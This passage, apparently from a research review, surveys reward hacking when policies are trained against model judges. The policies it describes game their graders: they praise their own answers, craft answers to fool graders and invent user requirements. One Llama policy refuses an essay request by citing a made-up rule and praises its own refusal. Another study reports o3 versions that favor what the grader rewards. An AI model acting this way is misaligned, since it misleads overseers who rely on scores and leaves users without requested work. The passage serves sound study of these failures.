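GPT-4o, which graded the answers in the evaluation, also tended to incorporate the policy's self-praise into its own assessment and gave very high scores. When the researchers deleted the praise by hand and had the answers graded again, the scores fell below those of a policy trained for the normal length of time, so the apparent improvement had hidden a decline. On the project page for *Generative RLHF-V*, the researchers warn that self-praise can distort scores on any benchmark that uses a similar judge.

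They suggest that overtraining weakened the judge's ability to read text in images, so it relied more on the policy's words, but they did not test this. They also overtrained the judge and the policy together, so the experiment can't show which caused the problem. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary judges also became more lenient when an answer came with a plausible justification, which points to a simpler possible explanation.

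### Pref-GRPO and nearly equal scores

In image generation, the policy generates several pictures for one prompt, and a pointwise reward model often gives them almost the same score. Wang and colleagues argue that these small differences in score lead to reward hacking. In their runs, the reward kept rising while the pictures got worse. Training on scores from HPSv2, a scalar model of image preferences, made the pictures badly oversaturated by about step 160, and training on scores from UnifiedReward made them unnaturally dark.

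The problem comes from dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO's formula. Suppose four pictures of a kayaker score 3.10, 3.11, 3.12 and 3.13. The mean is 3.115 and the standard deviation about 0.011, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would give the same advantages. GRPO therefore reinforces a difference of 0.03, which may be noise or a slight bias toward dark pictures, as strongly as a difference of 3. Wang and colleagues call this an "illusory advantage".

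Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with win rates from a pairwise judge, UnifiedReward-Think. The paper argues that win rates spread out between 0 and 1, so dividing by the group's standard deviation no longer magnifies tiny gaps. But the arithmetic doesn't fully support this. If the judge ranks the four pictures consistently, the win rates are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and the advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. A judge that ranks four equally good pictures by a trivial feature still produces advantages this large.

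Win rates limit the effect of a single extreme score. If four pictures score 3.10, 3.11, 3.12 and 3.30, the last picture's advantage is +1.73 when computed from the scores, but +1.34 when computed from win rates. Win rates can also help if the judge detects a real difference between two pictures that a pointwise model would score alike.

Wang and colleagues ran a control that separates these effects by converting UnifiedReward's pointwise scores into win rates while keeping the reward model the same. All the runs trained FLUX.1-dev, an openly available image generator.

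| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| UnifiedReward's scores | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| The same scores converted into win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.5 | 70.5 |

The conversion alone adds 0.7 points on UniGenBench, the team's own benchmark, and the pairwise judge adds another 5.1, so most of the measured gain comes from changing the judge. However, the conversion seems to help stability more than its 0.7-point gain would indicate, because the sample pictures from the third run show much less of the drift toward darkness.

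The researchers also reversed 10% of the judge's verdicts at random during training, and the UniGenBench score fell only to 67.9, which shows that the method tolerates random errors. A judge that consistently preferred dark pictures would be more dangerous, because it would push the policy in the same direction at every step.

UniWorld-V2 handles nearly equal scores differently, by discarding any group whose average score is high and whose scores barely vary. If the instruction is to turn a car red and every edit succeeds, the policy has little to learn from ranking the results. Discarding such groups avoids their inflated advantages, but the developer has to choose the cutoffs.

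### Small questions about an image

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaGRPO*, kept pointwise judging but changed what they asked the judge. They started with two pictures generated from the prompt "A tree in front partially hides a bench behind it", only the second of which matched it. The judge, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, gave both pictures an overall rating of 0.848 on a scale from 0 to 1. When asked whether the tree partially hides the bench, it gave "Yes" a probability of 0.592 for the first picture and 0.914 for the second.

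The probabilities matter here as much as the question, since both pictures would have passed with a plain yes-or-no verdict. This is one hand-picked example, but it shows how an overall rating can miss the detail a prompt depends on.

To apply the idea to any prompt, a language model first breaks the prompt into small questions. Some cover content, such as which objects appear and where, and others cover visual quality. The model is told to turn vague words into things a viewer could observe, so "Is the coffee hot?" becomes a question about steam rising from the cup. For each question, the judge's score is

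score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

The reward is the square root of the product of the average content score and the average quality score. A picture that scores 0.9 for content and 0.4 for quality gets √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, slightly less than the ordinary average of 0.65. A high score in one area therefore makes up for a low score in the other less than it would with an ordinary average.

The judge model answers each question by looking at the picture, and no fixed rule checks its answers. The reward is therefore not "verifiable" in the usual sense, though Huang and colleagues call it that. Smaller questions may be easier to answer correctly, but a policy can still exploit the judge's mistakes on them.

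The comparison below uses Bagel, a model that reads and generates images. The first two columns come from TIIF-Bench, which tests how closely a picture follows its prompt.

| Reward used in training | Short prompts | Long prompts | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 78.6 | 84.0 |
| HPSv3 | 78.5 | 77.1 | 83.4 |
| UnifiedReward | 79.2 | 77.3 | 83.7 |
| Overall rating from the same judge | 79.1 | 77.9 | 81.7 |
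| Small questions | 78.9 | 79.5 | 85.1 |

The reward based on small questions was the only one that improved all three scores, though it had no advantage on short prompts. This fits the idea behind the method, since long prompts contain more details that an overall rating can miss. Replacing the probabilities with plain yes-or-no answers lowered the last two scores to 78.9 and 84.0 and left the first almost unchanged.

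Huang and colleagues also trained Bagel to correct its own pictures. GRPO scores attempts relative to each other, so even if every correction makes the picture worse, the least bad one still gets a positive advantage. They therefore gave the lowest reward in the group to any attempt that failed to improve on the original. Without this rule, the score on long prompts fell from 79.5 to 77.8.

### RLR3 and limits on what a grader sees

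Rules can often check only part of an answer to a question about an image. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents RLR3, a method that handles that part separately from the rest. Several leading models draft a rubric for each question, in which every criterion has a weight and is either essential or additional.

Suppose the question asks what color the kayaker's jacket is and how the color helps in an emergency. An essential criterion, worth 0.6, is that the answer says the jacket is yellow. An additional criterion, worth 0.4, is that the explanation mentions visibility. A text model extracts the color from the policy's answer, and a fixed program compares it with "yellow". The same text model judges the explanation and awards it 0, 0.5 or 1.

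Yu and colleagues restrict what the model sees in each role. When it extracts a value, it doesn't see the correct one, because it might copy "yellow" from the rubric even if the policy wrote "red". As a judge, it sees a written reference to compare the explanation with. It doesn't see the image in either role, because it might work out the answer itself and credit the policy with it. Other rubric methods make different choices. In *RuCL* (2026), the judge sees the image, the correct answer and the policy's output together. *Genesis* (2026) uses a text model to score the policy's reasoning for flaws such as logical gaps and contradictions.

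RLR3 also prevents an answer from making up for failed essential criteria by meeting additional ones. If the policy gets the color wrong but explains visibility well, the reward is 0, even though the weighted sum would be 0.4. The reward is also 0 when an answer only partly meets two or more essential criteria.

Before adding up the criteria, RLR3 stretches scores that lie close together. For example, a document transcription with one error and another with ten might both score above 0.9. RLR3 spreads such scores between 0.5 and 1. UniWorld-V2's filter does the opposite, but stretching makes sense when a program has counted the errors, because the small gap then reflects a real difference in quality.

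The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on three datasets, using either RLR3 or ordinary RLVR, which rewards only the final answer. The figures are averages over 15 benchmarks in mathematics, counting, documents, charts and general questions about images. Before this training, the model averaged 73.5.

| Training data | RLVR | RLR3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 | 1.3 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 | 1.7 |
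| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 | 0.8 |

RLR3 scores higher on average than RLVR with all three datasets, but the gains are modest and uneven. With DeepVision, it scored higher on nine benchmarks and lower on six. For each run, the researchers saved ten versions of the model and reported the one with the best average on these same 15 benchmarks, which probably inflates every trained model's scores slightly. RLR3's rubrics also contain information from stronger models, which RLVR doesn't receive, so part of the gain may come from this extra supervision rather than from how RLR3 grades.

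### An audit of false positives

Yu and colleagues tested the grader separately on 1,000 ordinary answers and 1,000 bad ones. The bad answers included 250 of each of four kinds: those that never settled on a final answer, those that were irrelevant, those that were wrong but plausible, and those designed to fool the grader. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary answers and false-positive rates on the bad ones, counted by criterion.

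| Version of the grader | Accuracy, ordinary answers | No final answer | Irrelevant | Wrong but plausible | Designed to fool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLR3 | 95.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Also sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Also sees the correct values | 94.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No fixed program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

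The four versions are almost equally accurate on ordinary answers, and the version without a fixed program is slightly ahead. An accuracy test would therefore not have revealed that version's higher false-positive rates. With only 250 answers of each kind, differences of a point or two could be due to chance, but the standard version had the lowest false-positive rate in every column.

Even that version wrongly gave credit on 18% of criteria when scoring answers designed to fool it, and training would reinforce any such answer that a policy happened to produce. The correct labels came from a vote among leading models, so the audit can't reveal mistakes that those models share.

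### What benchmark gains show

A gain on a separate benchmark is evidence that training did more than raise the reward, because a policy that had only learned to exploit its judge would probably not get better at counting objects or reading charts. But many of the benchmarks in these studies use a language model to grade the results, and that grader may share the judge's weaknesses.

In the clearest case, Tournament-GRPO, Yang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both to supply the rewards and to grade the main results. Any feature that this model overrates would raise both the reward and the final score. The paper reports a gain of 4.5 points over the strongest baseline, but this result doesn't establish whether the policy's reports improved or only scored higher with that model.

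Grading the policy with a different model from the judge that trained it gives limited protection, because the two models can share weaknesses. In Zhou and colleagues' study, self-praise worked on both the judge and GPT-4o, a different model. Zou and colleagues found that judges from several developers favor the more informative answer even when people prefer the other one. A policy that learned to add impressive but unsupported details could therefore score well with a judge from one company and a grader from another.

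Even a grader that is accurate on average may favor the trained policy. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which grades UniGenBench, agreed with the majority of five human annotators on 83% of 400 items. Random errors would affect every policy about equally, so the comparison would still be fair. But reinforcement learning favors outputs that the training judge overrates, and if the grader overrates the same outputs, its errors will favor the trained policy. A check on outputs from other models may not reveal this.

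Fixed checks provide stronger evidence than a judge's opinion. Yu and colleagues used rules to grade answers with a set form, such as numbers and option letters, and left only open-ended answers to GPT-4o-mini. GenEval and T2I-CompBench use object detectors and other image-matching tools. On these two benchmarks, Pref-GRPO beat training on UnifiedReward's scores by 3.3 and 1.7 points, compared with 5.8 on UniGenBench. These tools also miss some flaws. A detector that correctly finds a kayak and a yellow jacket won't penalize a picture for being unnaturally dark.

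## Theory of training against an imperfect score

Image generators that made increasingly dark images and chat policies that praised their own answers both earned more reward while their outputs got worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of this failure, in which training on an imperfect proxy for the true goal leads to poor results on the true goal. The paper proved that if a policy may mix its possible behaviors in any proportions, an imperfect proxy is completely safe only when the proxy or the true reward is constant. So in principle, a policy could hack almost any judge. The proof doesn't cover how fast a policy learns from a particular judge, or which of the judge's mistakes matter.

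### Accuracy and the spread of scores

An accuracy test checks only the order of a reward model's scores, not how far apart they are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that this distance affects how fast a policy learns. They measure it as

reward variance = average of (score − average score)²

where both averages cover the outputs that the policy is likely to write for a prompt.

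Suppose a policy writes four captions for the kayaker photograph, each with a probability of 25%, and two reward models score them.

| Caption | True quality | Flat scorer | Spread-out scorer | GRPO advantage, flat | GRPO advantage, spread-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.9 | +1.34 | +1.40 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.3 | +0.45 | −0.58 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.6 | −0.45 | +0.41 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.49 | 0.1 | −1.34 | −1.24 |

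The flat scorer ranks all six pairs correctly. The spread-out scorer swaps B and C, so it ranks only 83% of pairs correctly, but its reward variance is about 735 times as large. If the advantage is the score minus the average, caption A's advantage is +0.425 with the spread-out scorer and +0.015 with the flat one. When each caption has its own adjustable logit, a small update with the spread-out scorer raises average true quality 20 times as much as one with the flat scorer.

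Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. Dividing the variance by 735 makes this minimum about nine times as long. High variance doesn't guarantee fast learning, since the result only sets a minimum time. The policy may also learn the wrong thing. In one of their experiments, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own scores, but it was inaccurate and true quality didn't rise to match.

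The spread of scores also depends on the policy. A judge that detects only glaring errors might separate a weak policy's captions well but give nearly all of a strong policy's captions the same score. Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model differed from one policy to another, which a single benchmark ranking can't reflect.

They tested the main claim on text, with a policy of 2.8 billion parameters and a strong reward model, ArmoRM, standing in for the true reward. They compressed ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, which produced a reward model that was perfectly accurate but flat. They also trained five ordinary reward models, which correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs. True reward rose much more slowly with the flat model than with the less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the ordinary models raised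 true reward more than ArmoRM's own scores did. In longer training, true reward leveled off sooner with the ordinary models and could fall. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which they made flat on purpose.

Those runs used RLOO, which compares several outputs for the same prompt, as GRPO does, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With that division, GRPO gives the flat scorer advantages as large as the other scorer's (last two columns), and the flat scorer's perfect ranking now makes its update about a third more effective.

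This holds only if the small gaps are real. If a judge's score for the same caption varies by 0.02 from run to run, the flat scorer has the "illusory advantage" problem that Pref-GRPO was meant to solve. The spread-out scorer's smallest gap is 0.2, so the same noise would hardly affect it. Razin and colleagues similarly note that multiplying all rewards by a constant amplifies noise along with the signal. With GRPO, then, a narrow spread is more likely to make training noisy than to slow it. The exception is a judge that gives whole-number ratings, because the policy learns nothing from captions with tied scores.

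The minimum-time theorem covers any policy that chooses tokens from probabilities, whatever the source of the reward, so it applies to a judge that scores captions by looking at the photograph. It doesn't directly cover win rates, because it assumes that each output has a fixed score, and a win rate depends on the other outputs in the group. It also doesn't cover an image generator such as FLUX.1-dev, which forms a picture by gradually removing noise instead of choosing tokens. The proof that an accurate reward model can be slower than an inaccurate one needs stronger assumptions, namely that every possible output has its own logit and that training follows the exact average over all outputs instead of a sample. Neither condition holds for real policies, so the evidence that the result extends to them comes from the text experiments.

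### Which scoring errors do harm

Accuracy also counts every misranked pair equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out which errors change what a policy learns. In their simplest case, where outputs have nothing in common, the logit of each output changes at the rate

probability of the output × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

A common output with a fairly good reward can therefore grow faster than a rare output with the best reward. Suppose the ideal caption has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a bland caption has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all other captions have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. The ideal caption's logit grows at 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.0144 and the bland one's at 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372, about 26 times as fast. Soon the policy almost always writes the bland caption. The average reward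 is then close to 0.8, so the ideal caption's logit grows very slowly, at its tiny probability times an advantage of only about 0.2.

If the judge wrongly gave the bland caption −1 as well, only the ideal caption would have a positive advantage, and the policy would move toward it directly. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can shorten training by an arbitrarily large amount as the ideal output's starting probability approaches zero. The table applies their categories to the kayaker.

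| Judge's error | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A bad answer scores above the best one | An invented red vest beats the yellow jacket | Harmful: can lead to reward hacking |
| A common bad answer scores above the policy's average but below the best answer | "A dark jacket" gets a middling score | Harmful: can stall learning |
| An answer gets a wrong score that is below the policy's starting average | The judge ranks two poor captions in the wrong order | Usually harmless |
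| An answer that the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | A caption in Latin verse gets full marks | Harmless at first |
| A common mediocre answer gets a low score | "Someone in a jacket" gets the lowest score | Can be helpful |

An error of the third kind does harm if the answer is actually the best one. The fourth kind needs more caution because the guarantee behind it weakens quickly with longer training. Suppose the scoring error is as large as possible, and a developer wants the final policy's probabilities to differ by at most 10 percentage points from those that correct scores would produce. In the simplest case, the overrated outputs must start with a combined probability below about 1 in 220,000 for one unit of the theory's training time, and below about 1 in 5 billion for two units. These are worst-case limits, but they do not rule out a rare exploit spreading in a long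 run.

GRPO's scaling should make it easier for the policy to move away from a mediocre answer. If one caption in a group of eight earns 1 and the other seven earn 0.8, dividing by the group's standard deviation raises the better caption's advantage from 0.175 to 2.65. This only helps if the policy generates a better caption and the judge scores it higher.

Training still stalled when Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train a small text model to follow two formatting instructions at once. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only that one, while the stricter reward could lead it to learn both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some cases, partial credit succeeded and the strict reward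 failed. A rubric that adds up points also gives partial credit, so a policy could learn to meet only the easy criteria. RLR3 guards against this by setting the reward to zero when an essential criterion fails, but the policy then needs some chance of meeting all the essential criteria from the start.

The researchers also adjusted the usual accuracy measure so that it ignores a misranking when the worse answer still scores below the policy's average. Across 13 reward models and four text policies, this version usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with those results stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

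These categories apply whether the judge reads text or images. For an image judge, a developer could estimate both quantities in the formula by sampling captions from the policy and scoring them. The preference for informative answers that Zou and colleagues measured looks like one of the harmful errors, because policies often add detail and the judges often reward it even when it is wrong. However, the theory is limited to one prompt at a time, with exact averages and a simplified policy. A real policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a behavior that is rare in captions could spread to them from another task where it is common and well rewarded.

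### Qualities that the score leaves out

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that some distortion is unavoidable, however good the reward model is. They adapt a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that workers shift effort toward the tasks that an employer can measure. The proof has four main assumptions:

- An output has several separate qualities.
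- The evaluation covers only some of them.
- The policy responds to the evaluation.
- The policy has a limited amount of effort to divide among the qualities.

Wang and Huang also assume that the policy behaves as if it gave each quality a weight. Write λ for the degree to which the reward, and not the developer's actual goal, drives its behavior:

weight of a covered quality = λ × weight in the reward + (1 − λ) × true weight

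weight of an uncovered quality = (1 − λ) × true weight

Suppose a developer cares equally about a caption's accuracy and its tone, but the judge checks only accuracy. With λ at 0.5 and the other weights at 1, accuracy gets a weight of 1 and tone gets 0.5. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the policy puts 80% of its effort into accuracy and 20% into tone. An even split would raise total quality by about 5%.

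The paper's general theorem is that a trained policy puts less effort than an ideal policy into qualities the score does not cover, and has lower overall quality. Because the comparison is with the ideal policy rather than the same policy before training, the theorem can hold even if training improves the policy in every respect. "Reward hacking" is therefore a weaker claim here than under Skalse and colleagues' definition. The paper has no experiments.

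Whether the result applies to a judge that checks many criteria depends on how one counts the qualities it covers. Wang and Huang argue that any evaluator with a single output score covers only one dimension, however complex it is inside. But in their proof, a quality counts as covered whenever the reward gives it some weight. By that count, a rubric with ten criteria covers ten qualities even if it adds them into one number. The developer's goal in their model is also a weighted sum, so a single score with the same qualities and weights would cause no distortion.

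More criteria should therefore help if their weights are sensible. The theorem still applies if even one quality that matters is missing, which seems likely for captions or conversation. It is less clear whether the theorem applies to a judge that compares two answers overall, because nobody has listed what affects its verdict.

Wang and Huang assume that the evaluation measures covered qualities correctly, but a judge that reads images can make mistakes even on these. A rubric can include "the jacket color is right" and the judge can still misread the jacket. Careful looking may also be an uncovered quality. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that an evaluator can give the same score to very different behaviors, which allows shortcuts, including answers that bypass the image. However, some qualities improve together. A policy that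 learns to look closely to get colors right may also get positions right, even if nobody checks them. Wang and Huang accept that such links reduce the distortion but don't expect them to remove it.

### How untargeted traits spread

Training can also make a trait more common when the reward gives it no weight at all. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its basic form,

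change in a trait's average = covariance(fitness, trait) / average fitness

An output's fitness in training is the factor by which an update multiplies its probability, just as an organism's fitness in biology is its number of offspring. A trait therefore spreads if the outputs that have it tend to earn more reward.

Suppose half of a policy's answers sound confident and half sound hesitant. A fixed check marks 70% of the confident answers and 50% of the hesitant ones correct, and each update multiplies the probability of correct answers by 1.1 before rescaling. After one update, the confident share rises from 50% to about 50.5%. If the updates continue until every answer is correct, the share reaches 0.35/0.60, or 58%, although the check does not measure tone. Soubki and colleagues found that the equation's estimates closely tracked changes in the traits of language models trained with GRPO.

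Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward seeking, in which a model works out what the scorer rewards and provides it.

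A simple count shows why variety could have this effect. With 10,000 updates and 10 tasks, a skill that helps on only one task gets about 1,000 updates. With 1,000 tasks, it gets about 10. A strategy that works on every task can benefit from all 10,000 in both cases. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion using a toy mathematical model, in which enough variety can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end even when it is very rare at the start. But looking carefully at an image also helps on many tasks. Which general strategy wins depends on how common each one is at the start and how much reward it earns, and the count includes neither factor.

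Evidence of reward seeking in real models is mixed. Researchers at Apollo and OpenAI taught versions of o3 that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another, and versions from later in training favored what the grader rewarded more. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and did not find it. The two models were trained differently, so the failed replication doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that RLVR doesn't always produce reward seeking.

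The selection argument doesn't depend on the type of input, so it should also apply when a judge reads images. Using one judge for many tasks could add to the selection pressure. If unsupported detail earns extra points in captions, chart explanations and answers about photographs, training reinforces the habit of adding it on all three tasks, but reinforces the skill of reading charts only on charts.

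## Training runs on text checked by a stronger judge

To tell whether a policy is hacking its judge, researchers need a separate measure of quality. Human ratings would be best, but a training run produces far too many outputs for people to rate. Most experiments therefore use scores from a stronger model, the gold-standard judge, as a stand-in for true quality. The experiments below all use text only.

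### The gold-standard design

The design goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers treated the scores of a scalar reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher, and used the labels to train smaller scalar reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy on a smaller model's scores and had the large model score the policy's answers.

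The policy's gold-standard score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the curve

gold-standard score = d × (α − β log d)

where α and β are constants and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from where they started. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which makes the peak later and higher. With α at 1, for example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5 and raises it from 1.36 to 1.79.

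More preference data helps too, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold standard and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise that gain by only about 40%. They selected or reweighted a fixed policy's answers instead of training the policy, so their result doesn't cover behavior that emerges only in training.

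Gao and colleagues named two problems that their experiments could not capture, and both appeared in a later experiment. A policy might actively manipulate the reward model, which theirs were too weak to do, and the gold standard might itself differ from what people want.

### Judges with and without reasoning

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to judges. The gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers. This model scored answers from the Tulu 3 preference data in whole numbers from 0 to 9, producing about 164,000 training examples. The smaller judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

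The judges without reasoning learned to output the gold standard's score directly. The reasoning judges first imitated both its written reasoning and its scores, then trained with GRPO on a verifiable reward:

reward = (81 − (judge's score − gold-standard score)²) / 81

The 81 is the square of the largest possible error, 9 points. If an answer's gold-standard score is 8 and the judge gives it 6, the judge's reward is 77/81, or 0.95. If the judge gives it 0, the reward is 0.21. An output without a valid score gets −1. In practice, this stage mainly fixed the layout of the judges' outputs, reducing the share that were malformed from 5–10% to less than 1%.

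The researchers then used the judges to train three policies: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight answers, and GRPO used the judge's expected score for each as the reward. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps on about 117,000 prompts that the judges hadn't seen. A full run took about 120 hours on 32 GPUs, plus another 32 to run a reasoning judge.

Every policy trained on a judge without reasoning ended up reward hacking. Most of them reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their gold-standard score collapsed. With larger judges, the gold-standard score peaked higher and collapsed later, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the collapse. A penalty for drifting from the original model didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths the researchers tried.

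With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold-standard score rose throughout training, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. Policies trained on the smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, eventually got worse, though less severely than those trained on its non-reasoning counterpart.

### A refusal that earned full marks

Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the Llama policy trained on the 4-billion-parameter judge had stopped doing what users asked, so the late jump wasn't an improvement. In one example, the user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success. The policy declined, cited a made-up rule against such requests, and added an assessment praising its refusal. They checked 100 outputs by hand and found the same strategy in all of them.

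The gold-standard judge gave the refused essay a 9. In its written reasoning, the judge treated the invented rule as real and concluded that the output contained nothing adversarial. The judging prompt included instructions to look for manipulation and mark it down, because policies in preliminary runs had produced similar outputs. Liu and colleagues rewrote the prompt several times to target this strategy, without success.

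The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that was not part of the experiment. GPT-4.1 compared each of the Llama policy's answers with a baseline model's answer on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark. The policy scored 89.6% on the 250 creative-writing prompts. Of the 28 models listed for comparison, only OpenAI's o3 scored higher, at 92.4%. The policy scored 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts.

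The two Qwen policies scored lower on the benchmark, and the paper's worked examples all come from Llama policies, so it is unclear how closely the others followed the same strategy. Still, one policy with 8 billion parameters, trained on a judge half its size, found a weakness that two much stronger models shared. Both models date from 2025, and the study doesn't test whether newer judges share the weakness.

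### Which part of the reasoning mattered

Liu and colleagues then varied the judges. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold standard on unseen answers (100 is perfect and 0 is chance) and what happened to the policies trained with that judge.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' gold-standard score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Collapsed |
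| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, medium-length reasoning | 86.0 | Better than with short reasoning |
| 8B, short reasoning | 79.9 | More severe reward hacking |

A judge's agreement with the gold standard was a poor predictor of how training turned out. The 14B judge with rubrics agreed with the gold standard slightly more often than any reasoning judge did, but the policies trained with it still collapsed. The gold-standard model had written a rubric for each prompt, so the judge had plenty of guidance.

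The "GRPO only" judges also reasoned, but they were never trained on the gold standard's reasoning. Skipping that training lowered the 4B judge's agreement by less than one point, yet it reversed the result. Liu and colleagues conclude that supervising the judge's reasoning, and not just its scores, can be critical.

The gold-standard score has another possible explanation, which is less favorable. A judge that imitates gpt-oss-120b's reasoning may also pick up its weaknesses. A policy that learns to fool this judge would then be more likely to fool gpt-oss-120b too, so its higher score would partly reflect the weaknesses the two judges share. The paper has no experiment that separates the two explanations.

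The length of the judges' reasoning also mattered. The researchers trained 8B judges on reasoning that the gold standard had written at low, medium and high effort. These judges averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens per verdict, respectively. Policies trained with the 43-token judge reached high rewards sooner and showed more severe hacking. The 200-token judge produced better policies, especially from Qwen2.5, but on average they didn't match those trained with the 982-token judge.

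Pairwise judging gave the same pattern, but training took about six times as long. The trained pairwise judge with reasoning picked the gold standard's preferred answer 94.8% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the one without reasoning. The Llama policy trained with the reasoning judge scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts and 86.2% on the harder ones, about level with o3 on both. It reached these scores by inventing requirements and presenting them as the user's. GPT-4.1 treated these as real and marked down the other answer for ignoring them.

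This study compares generative judges that reason with generative judges that don't, so it provides no direct evidence about scalar reward models. It also doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of reasoning, because the successful judges had received far more information from the gold standard than the others.

A later experiment had the opposite result. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained 4-billion-parameter judges with and without reasoning, and used each to train a policy of the same size. It rated the policies on an Elo scale, which converts wins and losses into points as in chess. The policy trained with the non-reasoning judge peaked at 961 points. The policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460, below the 542 reached with an untrained reasoning judge. In a separate test with judges saved at different stages, the most accurate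 judge did not produce the best policy. Reasoning alone evidently doesn't guarantee a good training signal, which is consistent with the failure of Liu and colleagues' GRPO-only judges.

### Planting a bias on purpose

In Liu and colleagues' runs, nobody knew in advance which weakness the policy would find. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, chose the weakness themselves. They model a judge's score as

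judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

and define reward hacking as a period in which the average bias term rises while average true quality stays flat or falls. In an ordinary run, only the total is visible. The researchers therefore built a reward whose parts they could track separately:

reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

A judge applies the task's rubric to give the clean score, which is between 0 and 1. A second judge sets the bonus to 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. A mediocre answer with a clean score of 0.6 and the feature scores 1.1 in total, so it outscores a perfect answer without the feature.

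Eight training runs used GRPO on Qwen3-4B, each with one of four planted biases. The tasks were instruction following and health questions. The biases favored certain words, warm closing phrases, a particular layout, or praise of the answer within the answer. Six of the runs ended in reward hacking.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
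| Instruction following | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instruction following | Warm phrases | Not given | No hacking |
| Health questions | Warm phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health questions | Layout | Not given | No hacking |

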